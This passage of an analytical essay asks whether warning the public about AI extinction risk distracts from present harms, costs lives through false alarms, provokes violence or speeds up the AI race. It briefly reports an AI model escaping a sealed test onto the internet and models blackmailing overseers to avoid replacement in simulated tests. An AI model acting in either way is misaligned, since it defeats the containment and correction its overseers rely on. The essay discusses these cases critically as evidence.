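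The larger third study did not reproduce the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. That fall only just missed the threshold for statistical significance, and it makes psychological sense, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program less important. But the third study's unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 corresponds to a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

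Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care much less about discrimination or misinformation, at least right away. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that messages about extinction motivated people least, since a subject that motivates people so little is unlikely to stop them from thinking about other dangers.

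The experiments have limits. Five headlines are a small dose compared with years of news. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas the distraction argument is about what people do when they have to choose. They rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms, which makes me doubt how carefully they used the scale. And Hoes and Gilardi's article reports only on harms from AI, so it doesn't test Pinker's fear about climate change and nuclear war. (They did ask about the importance of other societal issues, but the article itself gives no result.)

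Hoes describes the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* less carefully treats the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* summarises a survey in which students who had been made to think about AI safety gave more support to solving problems such as bias. Students who worried more about one set of problems also tended to worry more about the other.

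### What the pandemic did to climate change

Research on other crises comes closer to testing Pinker's worry. Covid-19 was an unusually good case because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", they fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. During the pandemic, 55 per cent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33 per cent chose Covid-19.

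Attention to climate change did fall, however. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

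Some findings do favour the original hypothesis. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the 2008 recession displaced concern about the climate, and suggest that by 2020 climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Australian wildfires and large climate protests between their two surveys may also have offset some of the pandemic's effect. TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says* presents political scientist Oleg Smirnov's study of tweets from 2020 and 2021 as evidence that concern fell. But tweets show what people are talking about, and the surveys suggest that people can stop talking about a danger and still worry about it.

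Pinker therefore seems to be wrong about a finite budget of anxiety, but he could make his argument about attention instead. He would need to show that governments do less about a danger when it gets less attention. The pandemic gives mixed evidence on this too. The United Nations postponed its 2020 climate conference in Glasgow by a year, but mainly because delegates couldn't safely meet. Britain adopted a stricter emissions target in 2021, even though tweets about the climate there had fallen by half.

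AI also takes up much less public attention than a pandemic that shut schools and offices, though its share is growing. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. A single poll can't show whether those people used to worry about something else.

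None of this rules out a small effect, and a small effect could matter. In the break-even example, adding one in 10,000 to the chance of nuclear catastrophe canceled the expected benefit of warning people about AI. No survey could detect an effect of that size. But the same uncertainty applies to every other subject that competes with nuclear weapons for space in the news, so it gives us no special reason to keep quiet about AI.

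### News, money and laws

Experiments on individuals can't establish how institutions will behave. Even if every voter worried about both discrimination and extinction, a parliament might have time for only one bill. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which it says leaves open questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

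Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that talk of extinction could in principle either reduce or increase attention to other dangers. If the total attention given to AI's dangers is fixed, more for extinction means less for bias. But alarm about extinction may also increase the total. Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's dangers, 80 of them about present harms. If alarm about extinction doubles the total and the share about present harms falls to half, the number of articles about present harms still rises from 80 to 100.

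Warnings about extinction may have drawn attention to AI's present harms in 2023. That spring, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald, who found that several measures of the attention and resources going to present harms rose substantially over the rest of the year. But OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, which would have drawn attention to AI's problems anyway. We can't tell whether present harms would have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

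The most systematic treatment of the argument is by Torben Swoboda and colleagues in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, critics say that talk of extinction

- increases hype and investment;
- lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- lets companies steer public debate towards future risks;
- leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

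A second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find the causal claims weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Google took its image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present harms still get a company's attention. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes and similar abuses but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

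This is a useful corrective, since the critics had mostly asserted these effects without evidence. But Swoboda and colleagues rely on a handful of examples, some of which are weaker evidence than they suggest. One is a bill that was vetoed, but legislators had still spent months on it. Another is President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. Their four effects also leave out the limit on legislators' time, which is central to the Noema essay. They discuss this limit only briefly, saying that attention is "not always zero-sum" but conceding that there may be some trade-offs. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause.

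Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, think that fear of extinction is already influencing policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 extinction warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament. They also discuss the Californian bill, which would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, and cite critics who say that such bills turn the American debate towards speculative threats. These examples show that politicians listened to the warnings, but not that they dropped a law on present harms as a result. The paper's account of American politics is also confused. It says that Vice President Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of policymaking, but Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of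 that agenda.

I know of no study that shows that talk about extinction has led a newspaper, funder or parliament to neglect present harms, and none that rules it out. The evidence from 2023 makes a large effect unlikely.

### The quarrel between the two camps

Researchers on present harms often call their field AI ethics, and researchers on loss of control and extinction call theirs AI safety. Scott Aaronson once joked that the two communities "despise each other" like the rival Judean liberation movements in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the two fields as largely parallel tracks of research.

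Häggström expected to find each side accusing the other of stealing the limelight. He found instead that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who fears extinction, considers it a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres left that part out when they quoted him. (Torres wrote the 2018 attack on Pinker's treatment of existential threats, under the name Phil Torres, and has since become a fierce critic of the AI safety movement.)

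Much of this imbalance has an innocent explanation. People who think the extinction risk is a fantasy have a good reason to want the public to talk about something else, whereas people who fear extinction can still accept that software discriminates. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the danger is real, which no study of attention can settle. Häggström also offers psychological explanations for his opponents' views, which he admits are speculative. He suggests, for example, that people who see politics as a struggle between privileged and marginalised groups have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone equally. This is no more helpful than the suspicion that safety researchers raise the alarm to distract people.

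Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways the camps can deal with each other: fight, ignore each other, work side by side on separate problems, or engage critically with each other and look for problems they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are most interested in the last.

### The renewed objection of September 2026

The objection became prominent again after Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that Coxon is sincere and that many people at the AI companies share his fear, but argues that a decade of such talk has made things worse. He estimates that people who warn of extinction have attracted close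 to a billion dollars in funding, and says that no work they sponsored has solved the core problem. His main charge is that their warnings have enriched the AI companies.

Other critics said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages us to ignore data centres and AI weapons. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that technology leaders present their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems".

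The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child pornography, and worries that talk of extinction obscures these harms. He also thinks it changes whom we blame. When Coxon had to explain on CNN how AI could kill us, he mentioned an OpenAI model that had escaped from a sealed test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". Ball sees this as a story about a company with poor security, and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

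That is a fair criticism of the reporting, but both descriptions can be true. A company left a security gap, and its model exploited it. People worried about hacking now and people worried about a superintelligence escaping in the future should both want companies to secure their tests, report such incidents and take responsibility for the damage.

Scott Alexander made this reply in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had already tricked it into producing racist slurs and drug recipes. He wrote that people who want less racist AI now and people who don't want "murderbots" to kill them later should join forces, because "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". Even Richards and colleagues, who think extinction very unlikely, expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command. That measure would also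 address one of Pinker's two main fears.

The reply works best for harms that nobody intends, such as a chatbot's slurs. It doesn't work for the wage theft that Bender and Hanna describe, where the software may be doing exactly what the employer wants. Better control over AI would, if anything, make such software more effective. The workers need labour laws and inspectors instead.

Some measures against one danger can do nothing about the other, or make it worse. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the public release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but would make it harder for outsiders to examine the models and could strengthen monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues mention cleaning biased training data, which helps people who suffer discrimination now but might do nothing to prevent extinction. In such cases legislators and funders do have to choose,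 and they can choose sensibly only if they have heard the arguments about both dangers.

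## Can a false alarm do harm, and who gains from raising one?

In his essay, Pinker blames false alarms for two of the most damaging mistakes of the past century. He says that fear of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion. If he is right, a groundless warning about AI could do much more harm than wasting people's time.

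### The missile gap and Iraq

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. A month later someone leaked the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, and Americans learned that the Soviets might already be far ahead in long-range missiles. Eisenhower tried to play the report down. According to We Are The Mighty's *This flawed government report triggered nuclear panic in Cold War*, this comforted some people, but many others concluded that he was hiding a weakness. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his successful 1960 campaign for president.

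Air Force analysts thought the Soviets could have hundreds of these missiles, while CIA analysts thought they had a dozen at most. Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports that the Soviets had four. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later called the missile gap a myth that "did great harm to the nation", in a taped conversation that appears in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

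Pinker overstates how much the missile gap myth contributed to the arms race. The United States already had more than 18,000 nuclear warheads in 1960, and Kennedy's government went on building missiles after it knew that the gap didn't exist. Fear of the gap made the build-up easier to justify, but it wasn't the only cause.

Less public discussion probably wouldn't have prevented the error. An essay from the CIA (1975) traces the dispute to "an information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed in late 1961. Before that, the estimates were "reasonable, although erroneous", according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* Eisenhower had some reassuring photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't show them to the public without revealing the flights, so the best evidence against the public alarm stayed secret. Secrecy doesn't excuse everyone,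 though. Kennedy had an election to win, and Day rejects the popular story that he was uninformed until he took office.

Secrecy did more of the damage in Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department thought that some aluminium tubes, a main piece of evidence, were probably for rockets. The government's public version left out most of these doubts. That month President George W. Bush said that America couldn't wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud.

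Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the United Nations Security Council in March 2003 that inspectors in Iraq had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began two weeks later, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the war and its aftermath. The inspectors were right, and American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

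So neither case shows that people should have talked less. Both would have gone better if more people had seen the evidence and the doubts. Bush's argument should make people who warn about AI uncomfortable, because they often argue the same way, that the stakes are too high to wait for proof. This argument leaves out the harm the response can do. If the danger is imaginary, a safety test does far less harm than a war.

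Most people who warn about AI want tests, treaties or a pause. But Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. That proposal requires much stronger evidence than a safety test does. Pinker also worries about the side effects of warnings. He says the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first partly because they want the option of a nuclear response to bioterror and cyberattacks.

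### The year-2000 bug

Pinker compares the danger from AI to the year-2000 or "Y2K" bug. He was in New Zealand, the first country to enter the new millennium, and at midnight he rang his family to tell them that nothing had happened.

The Y2K bug was real. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. In 1999 a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. A year later it would get 00 − 60 = −60, and might then reject the person's pension claim or stop working. Pinker supposes that programs would crash because they divided by zero, and remarks that nobody made clear why they would do that, but ordinary subtraction was enough to cause these failures.

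People imagined that the Year 2000 bug would empty bank accounts, bring down planes, melt nuclear reactors and launch missiles. Official forecasts were often calmer. In March 1999 a special committee of the United States Senate predicted "a bump in the road" for Americans, with no major or long-term breakdown of essential services, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee worried more about other countries, especially Russia's nuclear power stations and missiles. Even campaigners passed its report around. In *US Senate Y2K Report*, Balkam (1999), a member of a local preparedness group in Washington, recommended quoting it to sceptical journalists.

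Pinker's figure of $100 billion for worldwide Y2K repairs is probably too low. The US Commerce Department estimated that the United States alone spent about that much, and a common worldwide estimate is $300 billion, or about $50 per person.

Only a few things went wrong on 1 January. American intelligence lost data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome before anyone noticed the error in May.

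People disagree about whether programmers prevented a Y2K disaster or whether none was ever going to happen. The US Senate's Y2K committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). Steven Pinker compares the repairers to a man who sells elephant repellent and points to the absence of elephants as proof that it works. He notes that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. The Australian economist John Quiggin used the same evidence to argue that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke.

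This is a good argument, because if the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, those who skipped them should have suffered one. But countries that did little often depended less on computers, and many of them bought software that its makers had already repaired. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, also helped late starters learn from early ones. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said there were more problems overseas than the press reported, because people "were simply embarrassed" (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). He had spent two years urging people to prepare, though, so he is not a neutral witness.

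Most importantly, no large bank left its old mainframes alone to see what would happen. Waiting for things to break also works much better for one small business than for every bank at once, because the banks would all need the same programmers on the same morning. Repairing the big, old systems was probably worthwhile, and a lot of the checking elsewhere was probably a waste.

It would be even harder to find out whether an alarm about AI was false than it was with the Y2K bug. Programmers could test a machine for the bug by setting its clock forward, but nobody can test for the danger of superintelligence that way. Once the date had passed, people could also compare the countries that had prepared for the bug with those that hadn't. If governments restrict AI and humanity survives, we won't be able to check what would have happened without the restrictions.

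### What overreacting to AI could cost

The most obvious harm from a false alarm is that we might lose or delay the benefits of AI. If advanced AI could prevent one in a hundred of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, each year's delay would lead to about 600,000 preventable deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Even if AI could prevent every death, a reduction of more than 0.75 percentage points would be enough.

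This case for delay is strong only if people use the extra year to make AI safer. If they don't, or if there was no danger in the first place, the delay leads to 600,000 deaths without making anyone safer.

A delay might also become permanent. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the warning, told the online magazine *UnHerd* in November 2023 that it would be tragic if we never developed advanced AI. He welcomed the new attention to its risks after decades of neglect, but had begun to worry slightly that the reaction might go too far. He still thought this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier.

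Nuclear power shows how a society can abandon a useful technology. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors, and it shut the last ones in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal and gas power stations replaced the reactors and polluted the air. These deaths are not shown on television, and politicians are not blamed for them as they would be for an accident at a reactor they had kept open.

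Fear can also produce bad rules. Lawmakers who regulate a danger that doesn't exist yet have to guess what it will look like. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nobody knew whether danger began at that point, and such a rule can burden the developer of a large, harmless model while missing a smaller, dangerous one.

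Finally, people who have heard too many false alarms may ignore a real one. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate raised the expected number of deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Forecasters still issue warnings, because even more people would die without them. But a scientist who warns carelessly about AI may make people less willing to listen when other scientists warn about the next pandemic.

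In the break-even calculation, *F* stands for all these harms combined. Increasing *F* from 150 to 1,500 would raise the break-even probability in the first row from about 2 to about 13 per cent, so anyone who is sure that warnings are worthwhile should have a rough idea of how large *F* is.

### Threats and violence

Some critics fear that warnings will lead people to attack AI developers. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) reports that police arrested him outside OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail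 attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he also wrote about "our impending extinction".

Fear of extinction is therefore part of the motive prosecutors allege. The accused man pleaded not guilty, and in July his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). No court had yet decided what he did or why.

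Others assigned blame within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Replies pointed out that AI executives had often said the same things about their own products. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) also quotes Agustín Covarrubias, who runs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He thought it wrong to blame the safety community, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He said that preventing this takes continuous effort.

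An earlier case involved an activist directly. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* describes how the company told staff there in November 2025 to hide their badges and avoid clothes with its logo after an alleged threat. Callers had told police that a man was threatening to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The man had helped found Stop AI, a protest group that wants to halt the technology. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that he disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he had suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and is deeply committed to nonviolence.

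Many other incidents have nothing to do with extinction, or nobody knows what was behind them:

- Two days after the attack on Altman's house, police arrested two people over gunfire nearby. OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to him, as The Next Web (2026) reported.
- Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police named no suspect or motive.
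- A man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over a supposed theft. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, found this among several threats against AI companies.
- South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking, after the chatbot's answers had annoyed him (AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026)).

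Counting all of these cases as results of extinction warnings would greatly exaggerate the problem. Tens of millions of Americans are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and almost none of them have hurt anybody. Still, one attack can kill someone, and a disturbed person who believes "these people are going to kill us all" could plausibly come to see murder as self-defence.

A correct warning about extinction could inspire the same attack as a mistaken one, so the risk of violence belongs with the ordinary costs of speaking, *C*, and not with the extra harm of a false alarm. People who give warnings can reduce that risk by condemning violence plainly and explaining that it wouldn't work, since killing one executive would leave the companies, their models and their rivals in place.

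### Who gains from a warning?

Many critics suspect that talk of extinction is advertising. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and says the risks can also be real.

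His own research gives a reason to doubt this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, which promised efficiency and empowerment and showed AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies. When companies pay to persuade customers, they seem to prefer promising convenience to warning of catastrophe. Ellis and colleagues also report that executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products because the public has become so wary. Warnings of catastrophe may work better on investors, who buy a share in future power. But Nvidia, which makes the chips for AI, became the world's most valuable company under Jensen Huang, who has publicly criticised such warnings.

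Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes the broader accusation that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on the rest of us and spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, reporters who hear a warning from an insider assume that the insider knows best and hardly ask where the claim comes from.

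Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity. But the industry didn't invent the story. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Bostrom's 2014 book, which Ball mentions, came out before OpenAI existed. Ball also thinks the industry's leaders now believe their own myth. If so, their warnings may be wrong, but they aren't a marketing trick.

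Another charge is that warnings lead to rules that protect big companies from competition. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to rig the industry's rules in its favour. The column is partisan, but regulation can favour big companies in this way. If a compulsory safety audit costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half.

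In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers wanted it because they could sell illegal whisky. The comparison is useful because the Baptists were sincere. It also suggests we should look at what a rule says and not only at who supports it.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies raise the alarm to get protective rules. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to require licences for the most powerful models, which would have suited a company that could easily afford one. But OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, although a company seeking protective rules should have been pleased with it. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared almost every start-up.

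Pinker suspects that a "market" for gravitas rewards commentators for predicting disaster. Bengtsson's list of points from Pinker's 2017 talk also includes competition for status and money. These incentives may well influence some people. But there is also a market for optimism, and Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* was a bestseller.

We can't tell from these motives whether the danger is real. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. AI companies also profit when people feel safe, because customers buy more and politicians regulate less. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped raise more than $100 million for a political group that opposes strict AI laws.

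Motives do matter when we have to rely on someone's word. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning tells us nothing. A warning that costs the speaker something is better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

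When people make a sacrifice to raise an alarm, such as resigning, it is good evidence that they mean what they say but much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a particular researcher is five times as likely to resign in alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who had put the probability of a real danger at 10 per cent should then raise it to about 36 per cent, because odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9. But this calculation holds only if we picked the researcher in advance. A company with thousands of employees will probably produce an alarmed resignation sooner or later whether or not the danger is real, so the one that makes the news should raise our estimate much less.

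### When "could" becomes a date

A sincere warning can do the harm of a false alarm if people exaggerate it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) thinks this concern deserves investigation but objects to others repeating it as a date. "Could" describes only a possibility, while predicting extinction by a deadline requires separate arguments that developers will build dangerous systems by then, that somebody will use them, that the systems will defeat every safeguard, and that nobody will survive.

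The evidence that people usually cite doesn't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is or when it would happen. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models had resorted to blackmail in simulated companies when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Davila Montenegro points out that the tests deliberately limited the harmless options, so they reveal a dangerous kind of behaviour but don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use. The research group METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length has grown quickly, but the trend doesn't give a date for a catastrophe. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers measured their opinions rather than the risk itself, and found that many took extinction seriously and that they disagreed widely.

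A warning that sets a deadline can also lose credibility once the deadline passes. If humanity is still here in 2031, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary, even though a system built in 2035 might be just as dangerous as Coxon feared. Serazio mocks the open letter of March 2023 by describing its alarm as if it were this year's. But that letter warned of "profound risks" without giving a date for a catastrophe, so the years since haven't refuted it.

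Davila Montenegro sensibly advises editors to say near the top of a story whether a claim rests on an experiment, a forecast or a hypothetical scenario, to keep words such as "could" in the headline, and to disclose the speaker's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity. Forecasters should state their assumptions and say what observations would change their minds. Separating extinction from lesser disasters would also help, since a model that could cause a major cyberattack might not be able to kill everyone.

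Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10 per cent risk within a decade. A careful report of this estimate would explain that he works on safety at Anthropic, that the number is a personal judgement which no statistics support, and that other researchers put the risk far lower. It would also give the reasons for the estimate, what might change it, and what governments and companies could do to reduce the danger. This context takes a paragraph or two, while a headline only has room to say that a catastrophe "could" happen.

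## Can talking about the danger make it worse?

Even people who are sure the danger is real may hesitate to warn the public, because their warnings might help cause the catastrophe. If warnings did that, *m* in the break-even calculation would be negative, and speaking would be a mistake however probable the danger was. This is the strongest argument for silence, because proof that the danger is real would not weaken it. Pinker's case hardly depends on this argument, which comes mostly from people who fear superintelligence. They worry that warnings attract people who want to build the technology, give useful ideas to dangerous people, or teach AI systems to misbehave.

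### Did warnings start the race?

A warning that AI could end the world implies that AI could be immensely powerful, and some people who hear the warning will want to build such AI first. This seems to have happened at two of the leading companies.

Shane Legg, one of the three founders of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found. The journalist Cade Metz reported that Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014.

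OpenAI's origins are similar. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three months later he told Elon Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others launched OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board). He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind raise money and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the rest of the record supports him.

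Neural networks would have taken off without any talk of extinction, because researchers and companies could see for themselves that the technology would be useful. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within months Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding for their tiny firm. In 2017 Google researchers published the design behind today's language models.

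OpenAI probably sped up AI development. Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but had kept it from the general public. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Google rushed out a rival. The early warnings may therefore have brought powerful AI forward by a few years, though nobody can know what would have happened without them. A few years could matter a great deal if researchers need the time to solve alignment.

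The same warnings also drew people into alignment research, and it can be hard to separate the good effect from the bad. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly out of concern for safety. OpenAI later used the method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Critch and Krueger (2020) had warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that techniques for making an AI do what one user wants might make competing developers more willing to release powerful systems. If that kind of risk were a reason to keep quiet about the dangers of AI, it would also be a reason not to publish successful alignment research.

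These histories are weak evidence against warning the general public. Legg came to the subject through specialist circles, and *Superintelligence*, though it sold well, is a dense work of philosophy. Even if newspapers had ignored the danger, people who already wanted to build AI would still have read about it.

Private warnings can start a race too, as they did with the atomic bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues.

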